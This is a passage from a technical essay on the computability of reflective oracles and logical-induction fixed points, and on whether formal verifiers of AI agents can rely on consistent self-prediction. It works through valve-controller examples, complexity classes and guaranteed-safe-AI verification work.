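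A truth predicate assigns probabilities directly to sentences with "every" and "some", however deeply nested, and lets a verifier combine them by the rules of logic. It is therefore the better choice when the specification refers to the agent's probabilities under such quantifiers. The drawback is that the theory is ω-inconsistent, so its claims about "some time" are also unreliable.

Often the quantifiers apply only to the boiler's behavior. An engineer might prove in ordinary mathematics that the pressure stays below the limit forever if the valve opens at least once in every ten minutes. That theorem doesn't mention forecasts, so it needs no truth predicate. The engineer then needs only the probability that the controller leaves the valve shut for ten minutes in a row, and a program that simulates ten minutes and halts can query a reflective oracle about that.

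## Finding out whether the fixed point can be computed

Kakutani's theorem proves that a consistent forecast exists, but a controller needs the forecast's actual value. How hard that value is to find depends on the self-prediction map. For the damped valve controller, a pocket calculator is enough. For a few dozen programs that query one another, finding it may take too long. No program can compute a full reflective oracle.

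### Feeding the behaviour back in

For the damped controller, F(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, we can start with any forecast, work out how often the valve then opens, use that frequency as the next forecast, and repeat. If we start from 0, the forecasts are 0, 0.9, 0.18, 0.756, 0.295 and so on, alternately too low and too high. Each step multiplies the size of the error by 0.8, so after n steps it is 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.0113 after 17 steps and 0.0090 after 18.

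This calculation uses the answer, 0.5, which a verifier wouldn't know in advance. The proof of Banach's theorem supplies a bound that doesn't need it. Let F be a contraction, a map that multiplies every distance by at most some constant c below 1, and let x* be its fixed point. Each step is then at most c times as long as the one before, so the distance still to go after n steps is at most cⁿ(1 + c + c² + …) times the length of the first step:

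|xₙ − x*| ≤ cⁿ / (1 − c) · |x₁ − x₀|.

With c = 0.8 and a first step of 0.9, the bound is 4.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after 28 steps. The verifier does ten more steps than necessary because the fixed point's location is unknown. A constant close to 1 requires far more steps. If each step multiplied the error by 0.999, bringing an error of 0.5 below 0.01 would take about 3,900 steps.

At c = 1 the method can fail completely. If F(x) = 1 − x, a forecast of 0 leads to 1, which leads back to 0. The remedy is to make the next forecast the average of the old forecast and the resulting behaviour, which gives 0.5 in one step. Averaging also helps the damped controller. Its error then shrinks by a factor of ten at each step, so it needs two steps instead of 18.

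*Computational Problems in Metric Fixed Point Theory and their Weihrauch Degrees* (2015) covers maps that never increase distances. Averaging always converges for these maps, but the paper constructs a somewhat less well-behaved map on a disc, with exactly one fixed point, for which it doesn't. In finite dimensions, every computable map that never increases distances has a computable fixed point, but in infinitely many dimensions some have no computable fixed point.

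### Nearly true and nearly fixed

The residual of a forecast x is the distance between x and the behaviour F(x) that it produces. A forecast can have a small residual and still be far from every fixed point. For example, suppose a controller opens the valve slightly more often than forecast, so that F(x) = min(1, x + 0.001). A forecast of 0 has a residual of 0.001, but the only fixed point is 1.

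Which of the two a verifier needs depends on what it has to prove. If the controller will always read a forecast of 0, the valve opens once in a thousand minutes on average, so the forecast is almost right. If a forecasting program republishes the observed frequency each time, the forecast rises slightly with every update, and after a thousand updates the valve is always open. A safety proof that assumes the valve hardly ever opens would by then no longer apply to the boiler.

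For a contraction with constant c, a small residual means the forecast is close to the fixed point, because the distance between them is at most the residual divided by 1 − c. With c = 0.8, a residual of 0.001 puts the forecast within 0.005 of the fixed point. For min(1, x + 0.001), c is 1, so the bound does not apply.

A program can always find a forecast with a small residual if it is given a limit on how fast F can change. Suppose F never increases distances, and the program tries forecasts at intervals of 0.01. One of them lies within 0.005 of a fixed point, so its residual is at most 0.01. *Brouwer's fixed point theorem with sequentially at most one fixed point* (2011) similarly notes that the approximate version of Brouwer's theorem has a constructive proof, although the exact version has none. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One valve needs 101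 trial forecasts, while ten valves that respond to one another's forecasts need 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰.

### Finitely many queries become a game

A verifier often cares about a small group of programs that query only one another. For such a group, Fallenstein and colleagues derive the existence of reflective answers from Nash's theorem, without infinite-dimensional spaces. Their Theorem 5.1 starts with n queries, (M₁, p₁) to (Mₙ, pₙ). Each program may call the oracle at most B times, and only with queries on the list. The theorem turns the list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, who each choose 0 or 1:

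- n main players, one for each query. The probability that main player i chooses 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to query i.
- nB copy players, B for each main player, who supply independent samples of the oracle's answers.
- nB auxiliary players, one for each copy, whose payoffs force the copy to randomize with the same odds as its main player.

Main player i receives pᵢ for choosing 0. The expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that Mᵢ returns 1 when the copies replace the oracle. In equilibrium, the player's choices therefore satisfy the conditions for a reflective oracle: the player chooses 1 if that probability is above pᵢ, chooses 0 if it is below, and may randomize if the two are equal.

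The copies are necessary because the oracle randomizes again on each call, so one player making one choice cannot represent two calls.

The liar program makes one query, (L, 0.5), and returns the opposite of the answer. With n = 1 and B = 1, its game has three players.

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | 0.5 for choosing 0. For choosing 1: 1 if the copy chooses 0, otherwise nothing |
| Copy | 1 for choosing the same as the auxiliary player, otherwise nothing |
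| Auxiliary | 1 for choosing the same as the main player when the copy does not, otherwise nothing |

Let m be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and c the probability that the copy does.

1. The auxiliary player expects (1 − m)c from choosing 0 and m(1 − c) from choosing 1. The first exceeds the second by c − m.
2. If c were above m, the auxiliary player would choose 0. The copy would do the same, making c equal to 0, which is not above m. If c were below m, both would choose 1, making c equal to 1, which is not below m. So c = m.
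3. The main player expects 1 − c, which is 1 − m, from choosing 1, and 0.5 from choosing 0. If m were above 0.5, the main player would always choose 0, and if m were below 0.5, always 1. Both are contradictions, so m = 0.5.

The oracle therefore answers 1 half the time, which is the answer we already had.

For ten queries and two calls per program, the game has 10 × 5 = 50 players and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of choices. A full payoff table would list 50 payoffs for each combination. The full table is unnecessary because most players affect only a few others. An auxiliary player's payoff depends on three players, including itself. A program that makes two calls, and tosses no coins to choose between queries, can reach at most three queries, because its first query is fixed and the answer determines which of two others comes second. A few hundred numbers therefore describe the whole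 game.

A verifier could also skip the game and work through the cases. For each query, the oracle always answers 1, always answers 0, or may randomize because Mᵢ returns 1 with probability exactly pᵢ. Ten queries give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, each a system of polynomial equations and inequalities in at most ten unknowns. Computer algebra can in principle determine whether any such system has a solution, and a computer could plausibly check all 59,049. Fifty queries would give about 7 × 10²³ combinations.

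### PPAD and FIXP

Computer scientists have studied whether a better method could avoid this growth, mainly for Nash equilibria. They distinguish approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a little by switching strategies, from points close to an exact equilibrium. The first corresponds to a small residual and the second to a small distance from an exact fixed point.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is a problem in PPAD, a class that Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. In these problems, a short program describes an enormous network of one-way paths, where each point has at most one way in and one way out. We are given a point with a way out and no way in. Its path must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or the end of some other path. Following the path always leads to its end, but the path may have 2⁵⁰ points. One proof of Brouwer's theorem works this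 way, dividing the space into small cells and following a path through them to a cell where the residual is small.

In the mid-2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give one for every problem in the class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to games with only two players. Nobody has found a fast method for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

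Allowing a larger error doesn't make the problem much easier. In 2022 Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos studied games in which every player has two actions and a payoff that depends on only a few other players. With payoffs between 0 and 1, they proved that finding an approximate equilibrium stays PPAD-complete for any fixed error below one half. An error of one half requires no computation, since every player can toss a fair coin. The games of Theorem 5.1 also have two actions per player, and Fallenstein and colleagues can translate in the other direction too, writing any two-action game with rational payoffs as a set of oracle queries. A fast general method for finding reflective answers would therefore also find equilibria of these games quickly.

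A further difficulty is that an exact equilibrium can be irrational, even in a small game with simple payoffs. Suppose we change the liar program so that it queries itself twice at the threshold 0.5 and returns 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. The game for this program has five players. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x². By the usual argument this probability must equal 0.5, so x = √0.5, about 0.707.

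Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for exact fixed points of functions built from basic arithmetic, maximum and minimum. They proved that finding exact equilibria for three or more players is FIXP-complete. They also proved that getting within any fixed distance below one half of an exact equilibrium, even for a single probability, is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. That sounds like a school exercise, but nobody knows a fast method for it. (With two players and rational payoffs there is always a rational equilibrium, and the exact problem is in PPAD.)

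These results all concern the hardest cases. If fifty controllers respond only weakly to one another, their joint response is a contraction, and repeated forecasting finds the fixed point in moments. I expect the difficult cases to be groups of programs with sharp thresholds, where each program's choice can reverse the choices of several others.

### Computable maps without computable fixed points

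In all these cases, a computer can eventually find a fixed point, even if slowly. For continuous maps in general, it may never find one. A map F is computable if a program can calculate F(x) to any requested precision from a good enough approximation of x. A point is computable if a program can calculate its coordinates to any requested precision.

*Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) reports that some computable map from the unit square to itself has no computable fixed point, a result due to Orevkov in 1963 and Baigger in 1985. Orevkov worked in a Russian school of constructive mathematics that admits only computable points, and Baigger modified his example to cover the whole square. By Brouwer's theorem Baigger's map has fixed points, but no program can approximate any of them to arbitrary precision. This is a stronger result than an uncomputable map with an uncomputable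 fixed point, which is easy to construct. For example, the map that moves every point of the square halfway towards an uncomputable point a has a as its only fixed point, but *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008) points out that this map is uncomputable too.

The construction needs a computable list of intervals that contains every computable number from 0 to 1 and still leaves gaps. We can make such a list by running all programs side by side. Once the kth program has printed a number precisely enough, we add an interval of length 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ around it. The lengths add up to at most one quarter, so most numbers stay uncovered, and none of those is computable. Baigger's map moves every point whose two coordinates both lie in such intervals, including every computable point. Its fixed points lie on horizontal and vertical lines that run across the square.

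This cannot happen with a single valve. If some rational forecast is exactly right, it is a computable fixed point. If none is, every rational forecast is either too low or too high, and a program can tell which by calculating F(x) precisely enough. The program can then repeatedly halve the interval from 0 to 1, each time keeping the half whose lower end is too low and whose upper end is too high. This test has no counterpart in a square, where a forecast can be wrong in any direction. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) finds the same difference between one dimension and two.

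Even with one valve, no single program can find a fixed point of every map. Let F(x) be x + s, cut off at 0 and 1, where s is a number that the program can read only to finite precision. If s is positive, however small, the only fixed point is 1. If s is negative, the only one is 0. If s is exactly 0, every forecast is a fixed point, and the program must eventually give an answer accurate to within 0.1. By then it has read only finitely many digits of s, all zeros. A tiny positive s and a tiny negative s start with the same zeros, so the program would give the same answer for both, although one requires an answer near 1 and the other near 0.

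A verifier can avoid both problems by proving that F has only one fixed point. A program can then discard small cells of the square where the residual is clearly above zero, until the remaining cells all fit inside a region as small as we like. The 2011 paper on Brouwer's theorem proves a constructive version of the theorem under a somewhat stronger uniqueness condition. This method fails on Baigger's map because none of the map's fixed points is isolated. A search on that map does find forecasts with residuals as small as we like, so the map's behaviour is predictable to any practical accuracy, but the forecasts do not converge to a computable point.

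### No program is a reflective oracle

A short argument settles whether a full reflective oracle can be computed. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. Let S be the program that takes the code of a program M, makes this calculation for the query (M, 0.5), and prints 1 if the result is above one half and otherwise 0.

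1. If M is an ordinary program that prints 1, the oracle answers 1 with certainty. The calculated value is at least 2/3, so S prints 1.
2. If M prints 0, the oracle answers 0 with certainty. The calculated value is at most 1/3, so S prints 0.
3. If M never halts, S prints one or the other, and we don't mind which.

S therefore separates programs that print 0 from those that print 1, and it always stops. The diagonal argument at the start ruled out such a perfect predictor, so no reflective oracle is computable.

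The oracle is uncomputable because it must answer for every program, including those that may run forever. Self-reference between agents is not the cause, since the programs in this argument never call the oracle. If a verifier considers only finitely many programs, with known bounds on their running time and oracle calls, the problem is again the finite game, which a computer can solve given enough time.

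### Guesses that settle eventually

The original existence proof for reflective oracles relies on the axiom of choice and gives no procedure for computing one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* constructs a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. This means a program can make repeated guesses at each of the oracle's answers, and the guesses converge to the right value, but nobody can calculate how long this takes.

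The program lists all queries and works through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level k it does the following.

1. It guesses the oracle's answers to the first k queries, as probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps each, using the guesses whenever they call the oracle. It allows a small margin for rounding and ignores any run that reaches a later query. The output probabilities it counts are therefore minimum values.
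3. It rejects the guesses if these minimum values already contradict them. For example, if M returns 1 with probability at least 0.6, then the guess for (M, 0.5) has to be 1.
4. If the guesses survive, it refines them at level k + 1, where each old guess may change by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If no refinement survives, it goes back a level and tries something else.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its true answers gives guesses that survive at every level, so the search never runs out of guesses to try. Each level has only finitely many possible guesses, so the search can return to that level only finitely often. Every guess therefore eventually stops changing, and the paper proves that the limits form a reflective oracle.

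The liar program L shows how abrupt the changes can be. Suppose the search first guesses 0 for (L, 0.5), and L needs a hundred steps to assemble its own code. Nothing contradicts the guess for nearly a hundred levels. Then L finishes, and under the guess of 0 it returns 1 almost every time, which requires an answer of 1. All the refinements near 0 fail for the same reason, so the search has to go back to an early level and start again from 0.5.

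Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to their stricter "step" oracles and to programs with more than two outputs. They also distinguish two senses of "computable" that people often confuse. A number is estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision chosen beforehand, and limit-computable if a program's guesses approach it but we don't know how close they are at any point.

This difference is decisive for a verifier. Suppose a program simulates the boiler for a trillion steps and returns 1 if it bursts. Until the search reaches the level at which this program finishes, the search can keep a guess of 0 for the query at the threshold 0.001, and the verifier can't tell that 0 from a well-founded one. The guess eventually improves, but no program can calculate how long to wait for each query. If one could, we could wait that long and read off the answer to within 1/3, which would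 make the oracle computable, and it isn't. Verifying a specification such as "the probability of a burst is below 0.001" requires an error bound, which a limit-computable forecast doesn't have.

The search also selects one oracle among many. The conformer opens the valve when the oracle answers that it will, so a search that tries low guesses first keeps 0, and one that tries high guesses first keeps 1. Two teams that run the same algorithm with different orderings could each get consistent forecasts and still disagree about whether the valve will open.

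### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives up the exact fixed point over all sentences. Each day, its algorithm computes an approximate fixed point over a finite set of sentences, producing a sequence of probability assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The algorithm calculates each assignment exactly, as a finite list of fractions, so the controller can read the probabilities.

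The construction treats probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

To set the day's prices, the algorithm first combines the traders into one. It gives each a budget and a weight, so that if any trader could beat the market without limit, the combination could too. Let T(V, φ) be the number of shares in φ that this combined trader buys at prices V, with a negative number for sales. The proof then uses the map

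V(φ) → V(φ) + T(V, φ), cut off at 0 and 1,

which raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. The trader's orders mention only finitely many sentences, so V is a point in a finite-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's theorem supplies a fixed point. At that point the trader buys only at a price of $1 and sells only at a price of 0, and neither can make money.

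Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, so the definition requires orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader who bought one share at any price below 0.5 would push the price to 1, and by selling one share at any higher price would push it to 0, just as the contrarian controller does. A trader who buys 0.5 − v shares at price v produces a fixed point at 0.5.

The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions one by one until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The trader's total gain over all days therefore stays below $1. The algorithm can check each list in finite time because only finitely many sentences are involved, and it must succeed because the gains vary continuously with the prices. The search works because it only needs a small gain, much like a small residual, and not prices close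 to an exact fixed point.

### What the prices imply about themselves

The 2013 reflection principle requires certainty about every probability that lies in an open interval. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate version for sequences of sentences, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, that a program can write down efficiently. For any interval from a to b, and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that

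if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ.

If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval by more than the margin, the statement in quotation marks gets a probability below εₙ. Statements about the prices are therefore priced nearly correctly whether Pₙ(φₙ) is inside or outside the interval, as long as it clears the endpoints by more than the margin.

This scheme can accommodate a controller that defies its forecast. Suppose the controller opens the valve on day n if and only if Pₙ("the valve opens on day n") is below 0.5. A theorem in the same paper implies that this price tends to 0.5. The price cannot stay at or just above 0.5 permanently, because the valve would then stay shut, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for about 50 cents each. It cannot stay just below 0.5 either, because the valve would then open every day, and a trader could keep paying about 50 cents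 for shares worth a dollar.

So the price keeps crossing the threshold by tiny amounts, and the running share of days on which the valve opens repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one half. The controller is deterministic, as in the 2013 logic, but the number it reads varies slightly from day to day, so the valve doesn't stay shut. Rounding to three decimal places changes little. The controller then reads 0.500 or more for any price from 0.4995 upwards, and the price tends to 0.4995 instead.

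It is also roughly true that, given that a sentence's price will be above 0.95 on some later day, today's conditional probability for the sentence is at least about 0.95. This is close to the trust in a successor that motivated the probabilistic truth predicate. The theorem replaces the sharp condition "above 0.95" with one that takes effect gradually, because the sharp version is false for paradoxical sentences. For example, a sentence that is true exactly when its later price is below 0.5 is certainly false given a later price of 0.5 or more.

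The main weakness for verification is that these theorems describe only the long run. They guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day, and they give no usable bound on the errors εₙ. Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 1 − ε. If such a function existed, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price falls too low after that day. No program can decide this for a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic.

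The algorithm is also far too slow to run, because it sets each day's prices by trying combinations of fractions until one works against a mixture of traders that grows every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An engineer who has to certify the boiler for its first year could in principle compute every price for that year, but all of them could be badly wrong without contradicting the theorems.

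## Judging what an existence proof lets a verifier assume

A verifier that cannot compute a consistent forecast may still have a proof that one exists, but it can't use that proof in place of the forecast. A theorem can prove that a consistent self-model exists without showing that the agent behaves as the model describes, so a safety proof can't assume that behavior from existence alone.

The contrarian controller's only consistent forecast is 0.5. Suppose the specification allows at most a 0.001 probability that the valve stays shut for a given ten minutes. If the valve opens with probability 0.5 each minute, independently of the other minutes, it stays shut for ten minutes with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The controller meets the specification, but only if four further things are true of the boiler.

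### What the proof leaves open

The verifier has to know which fixed point is in question. The contrarian has only one, but the conformer, which does what the forecast predicts, has three, and Kakutani's theorem doesn't determine which one applies.

The agent's code also has to read the forecast that the proof describes. A controller that reads last week's copy, or a rival forecasting service, may receive 0.51 and keep the valve shut. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues design meet this condition because each agent's whole program is a call to the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues likewise construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A verifier usually gets an agent that somebody else built, and if the agent is a neural network, there may be no line of code that calls the oracle.

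Next, the controller has to randomize with the right odds. At a forecast of 0.5, it does equally well by opening the valve or keeping it shut, so its goals give it no reason to toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition with James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's self-ratification. An action self-ratifies if it still looks best after the agent counts its own choice of that action as evidence. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, "heads" fails this test and a fair coin toss passes. Passing means that an agent already tossing a coin has no reason to stop, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to start. If the controller always keeps the valve shut at a tie, then under a steady forecast of 0.5 the valve stays shut for ten minutes with probability 1.

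Finally, the hardware has to do what the code describes. Suppose the random number generator draws one bit when the boiler starts and repeats it forever. Across a thousand such boilers, about half the valves open in any given minute, as forecast, but the other half never open. The definition of a reflective oracle requires separate calls to be independent, but a faulty chip can violate that requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

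Dalrymple and colleagues also give a way to adjust a guarantee for possible errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and an ε of one in ten thousand, that lower bound falls to about 87% after a day. An existence proof gives no value for ε, so someone has to get it from the code and the machine.

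### One program, three oracles

Even if the agent does call a reflective oracle, the argument still has a quantifier error. The theorem proves that at least one reflective oracle exists, but a verifier that doesn't know which one the agent calls needs a result that holds for all of them.

The conformer illustrates the difference with its program, C = O(C, 0.5), which returns whatever the oracle answers about it. An answer of 1 means "open the valve". If the oracle answers 1 with a probability above 0.5, the definition requires that probability to be 1. If the probability is below 0.5, it must be 0. At exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random. The probability can therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1, and each value has a different effect on the boiler.

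| Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that the valve stays shut for ten minutes | Specification (at most 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | violated |
| 0.5 | about 0.00098 | met |
| 1 | 0 | met |

A verifier could prove that some reflective oracle makes this controller safe, and also that some reflective oracle makes it leave the valve shut forever. The code is identical in both cases, so inspecting it cannot show which behavior will occur.

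### Every equilibrium has an oracle

The conformer is a deliberately simple program, but more sensible agents have the same problem, because Fallenstein and colleagues showed that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle.

Suppose one boiler has two relief valves, each with its own controller, and one open valve is enough to keep the pressure down. Opening a valve wastes steam, so a controller gets utility 0.8 for opening its valve, 1 for keeping it shut while the other is open, and 0 if both are shut. The specification requires at least one open valve in every minute.

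This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one valve always opens and the other never does, which meets the specification. In the third, each valve opens with probability 0.8. Each controller's expected payoff is then 0.8 for either action, so neither can gain by switching. But the controllers randomize separately, so both valves are shut with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one minute in 25.

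Let each controller be an agent of the kind in Theorem 4.1, which chooses between its two actions by sending the oracle one query about a program that compares them. Call the two controllers' programs E₁ and E₂. The following argument produces an oracle for any of the three equilibria, and it works the same way for more agents.

1. Pick an equilibrium. Let O be an oracle that answers 1 to the query about each controller's program with the probability that the equilibrium gives to opening that controller's valve. Its other answers can be anything.
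2. By Theorem 4.1, O is reflective on these two queries.
3. Theorem 2.1(ii) lets us repair the other answers. For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and gives the same answers as O outside R. Let R contain every query except the two about E₁ and E₂.
4. When E₁ and E₂ run, they call the oracle only with those same two queries. They therefore behave the same way under O′ as under O, and O′ is reflective on these queries too.

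So O′ is reflective on all queries and makes the valves play the chosen equilibrium. Knowing that a reflective oracle exists doesn't rule out any equilibrium of the game, including one that leaves the boiler with no open valve one minute in 25.

The controllers might learn to play a good equilibrium, but Wyeth and colleagues remark that it isn't clear why players should learn to play any particular one. They do prove that certain learning agents approach best replies in every computable game: for any margin ε, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. This is progress on how agents might reach an equilibrium without being told what it is. But a verifier would also need to know how fast the agents converge and which equilibrium they reach, and the theorem establishes neither.

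### A proof about nothing

An existence proof is still useful because a safety proof can be vacuous without one. Suppose the contrarian's programmer breaks ties in favour of opening, so the controller opens the valve if the forecast x is at most 0.5 and otherwise keeps it shut. Then F(x) is 1 when x ≤ 0.5 and 0 when x > 0.5. Here is a proof that the boiler never bursts if x is a consistent forecast for this controller.

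1. Suppose x is consistent, so that x = F(x).
2. If x is at most 0.5, then F(x) is 1, so x is 1. But 1 is not at most 0.5.
3. If x is above 0.5, then F(x) is 0, so x is 0. But 0 is not above 0.5.
4. Both cases end in a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. So the boiler never bursts.

Every step of the proof is valid, so a proof checker would accept it. The checker would also accept the same proof with "the boiler bursts tomorrow" as its conclusion. Logicians call such a proof vacuous, because it makes a claim about all consistent forecasts when none exist. The forecasting program on the real boiler still has to publish a forecast, and if it publishes 0.6 every minute, the valve never opens.

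A verifier can guard against this by also requiring a proof that at least one consistent forecast exists, which Kakutani's theorem and related theorems can supply. A claim of the form "every consistent self-model is safe" then can't be true merely because there are no consistent self-models.

However, it would be a mistake to get the second proof by changing only the model of the controller. The verifier might declare that at a forecast of 0.5 the controller may open the valve with any probability from 0 to 1. The enlarged map meets Kakutani's conditions, and 0.5 is a fixed point. The map still includes what the real controller does, so it over-approximates the possible effects, as Dalrymple and colleagues ask of a world model where feasible. The error occurs when the verifier then keeps only the behaviours that match their forecasts. The real controller responds to a forecast of 0.5 by opening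 the valve with probability 1, so the verifier discards that behaviour and keeps one in which the valve opens with probability 0.5, which the controller never does. A sound abstraction has to keep every behaviour that the real system can show, and restricting a model to its fixed points can remove some of them.

### What existence does establish

The existence theorem also ensures that a verifier can assume a reflective oracle without reaching a contradiction, provided ordinary mathematics is consistent. Suppose a verifier instead assumes "let P be a program that reads the code of any program, always stops with an answer of 0 or 1, and is right about every program that returns 0 or 1". The diagonal argument refutes this assumption, so the verifier can prove anything from it, including that any boiler is safe. But a contradiction derived from "let O be a reflective oracle" would prove that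 no reflective oracle exists, contrary to the theorem. No diagonal argument can therefore refute that assumption, however a program uses the oracle against itself.

If a proof starts with "let O be a reflective oracle" and reaches a conclusion that doesn't mention O, the conclusion is a theorem in its own right, because reflective oracles are proven to exist.

The existence proof guards only that one assumption against contradiction. If the verifier also assumes that a controller with a fixed tie-breaking rule reads its own forecast as an ordinary number and behaves as forecast, the contradiction can return, as it did for the contrarian.

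A third benefit appears when there is only one fixed point. For the liar program, every reflective oracle answers 1 with probability one half, so a verifier can reason about the forecast without knowing which oracle the program calls.

Suppose the controllers of the two valves run the same program and send the oracle the same query, about one program E that compares opening a valve with keeping it shut. Let v be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that each valve opens with probability v.

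1. Opening has utility 0.8. Keeping the valve shut has expected utility v, the probability that the other valve is open.
2. If v were below 0.8, opening would be better, so the oracle would always answer 1. But then v would be 1.
3. If v were above 0.8, staying shut would be better, so the oracle would always answer 0. But then v would be 0.
4. So v is 0.8 under every reflective oracle.

The two equilibria in which the valves take different roles are no longer possible, because two controllers that make the same query have the same odds. Both valves are shut in 4% of minutes, whichever reflective oracle the controllers call, so the verifier can conclude that the design violates its specification without computing any oracle. The uniqueness of this result doesn't show that the real controllers call a reflective oracle, or that their two random choices are independent.

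### The value of a model that nobody can run

Fallenstein and colleagues defend reflective oracles as an idealization, not as a tool for verifiers. Statisticians and economists have long used the perfect Bayesian reasoner, who works out every consequence of each possible action, as a first approximation to real people and machines. Real agents fall short of this ideal partly because their computing power is limited and partly because they are part of the world they reason about. Studying an idealized agent that has unlimited computing power but is part of its world might help researchers tell which features of real systems come from which cause.

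Demski and Garrabrant broadly agree. They imagine a programmer who complains that nobody would run a theorist's abstract model, and a theorist who replies that the point is to understand something that also matters for programs people do run. They side with the theorist but warn that whatever makes a model intractable can also make it too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. They name unlimited processing power as one of the major limitations of agents based on reflective oracles. It means that such agents know all the consequences of their own beliefs.

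For a verifier, this limitation matters most where an agent makes mistakes. An idealized controller always finds the better action, but a real one with a tenth of a second to decide may run out of time and choose the worse one. A safety proof that relies on the idealized controller's good judgement would not cover those mistakes.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) are more enthusiastic in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider reflective AIXI, a version of the ideal agent AIXI with access to a reflective oracle, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They favor it mainly because some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent by running longer and longer. They too regard the reliance on unlimited computation as a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the model would treat an AI system that improves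 itself.

A harsher view, with a good argument behind it, is that an uncomputable self-model is useless for verification, whatever its value to theory. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the verifier as an algorithm that takes a policy and a world model as inputs, and no algorithm can compute a full reflective oracle. They also rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Long-run convergence is enough for level 6, but they hold that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier has a bound on how far it has converged after a finite time. A limit-computable oracle comes with no such bound.

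This argument holds only for a verifier that needs the oracle's answers as numbers. A verifier can instead reason from the oracle's definition, which takes a few lines to write down. The proof about the two identical valves took four steps and required no computed answers. Mathematicians often prove things about uncomputable objects, and a computer can check those proofs.

Uncomputability is a bigger problem for the premise that the agent consults the oracle. If no program can be a full reflective oracle, then no controller running on an ordinary computer can call one. At best, it can call a table of answers for a finite list of programs that query only one another. Such a table can be exactly right for those programs, and the definition then applies to it. But somebody still has to build the table and check it, because the existence theorem gives neither a way to construct the table nor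 evidence that a particular table is correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI in 2025 and 2026

A short search of work on guaranteed safe AI from 2025 and 2026 found no verifier that assumes a fixed-point self-model, but the search was too narrow to show that none exists. The examples it found assume as little as possible about the agent, which avoids the question.

*Containment Verification* (2026) treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action, and verifies the software between the AI and the outside world. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to attach a proof to each tool request, such as a payment or a hotel booking. The proof must show that the action complies with an agreed contract in every case the model of the tools allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The guarantee covers malicious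 agents, and it rests on assumptions about the Airlock, the proof checker and the tool descriptions. It doesn't require predicting what the agent will request, so there is no need to determine which prediction is consistent.

Verifiers of AI agents also face more immediate problems than self-prediction. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on large language models and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only about 25% to 34% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

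Theorists still use fixed-point self-models to study learning agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can include itself among the things it predicts, exists for a class of starting weights on programs. They aim to describe agents that learn about one another while sharing a world. A verifier that relied on the theorem would still have to show that a particular deployed agent predicts and acts this way.

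## Testing whether a deployed agent is at a fixed point

An agent might reach a consistent self-prediction by learning. A controller with a record of its own behaviour can revise its forecast every minute, and the forecasts may settle on one that comes true. Game theorists have studied a version of this question since 1993, for players who learn to predict one another. Their results depend on which possibilities the learner considers, and a learner that predicts itself can easily omit the true one.

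### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

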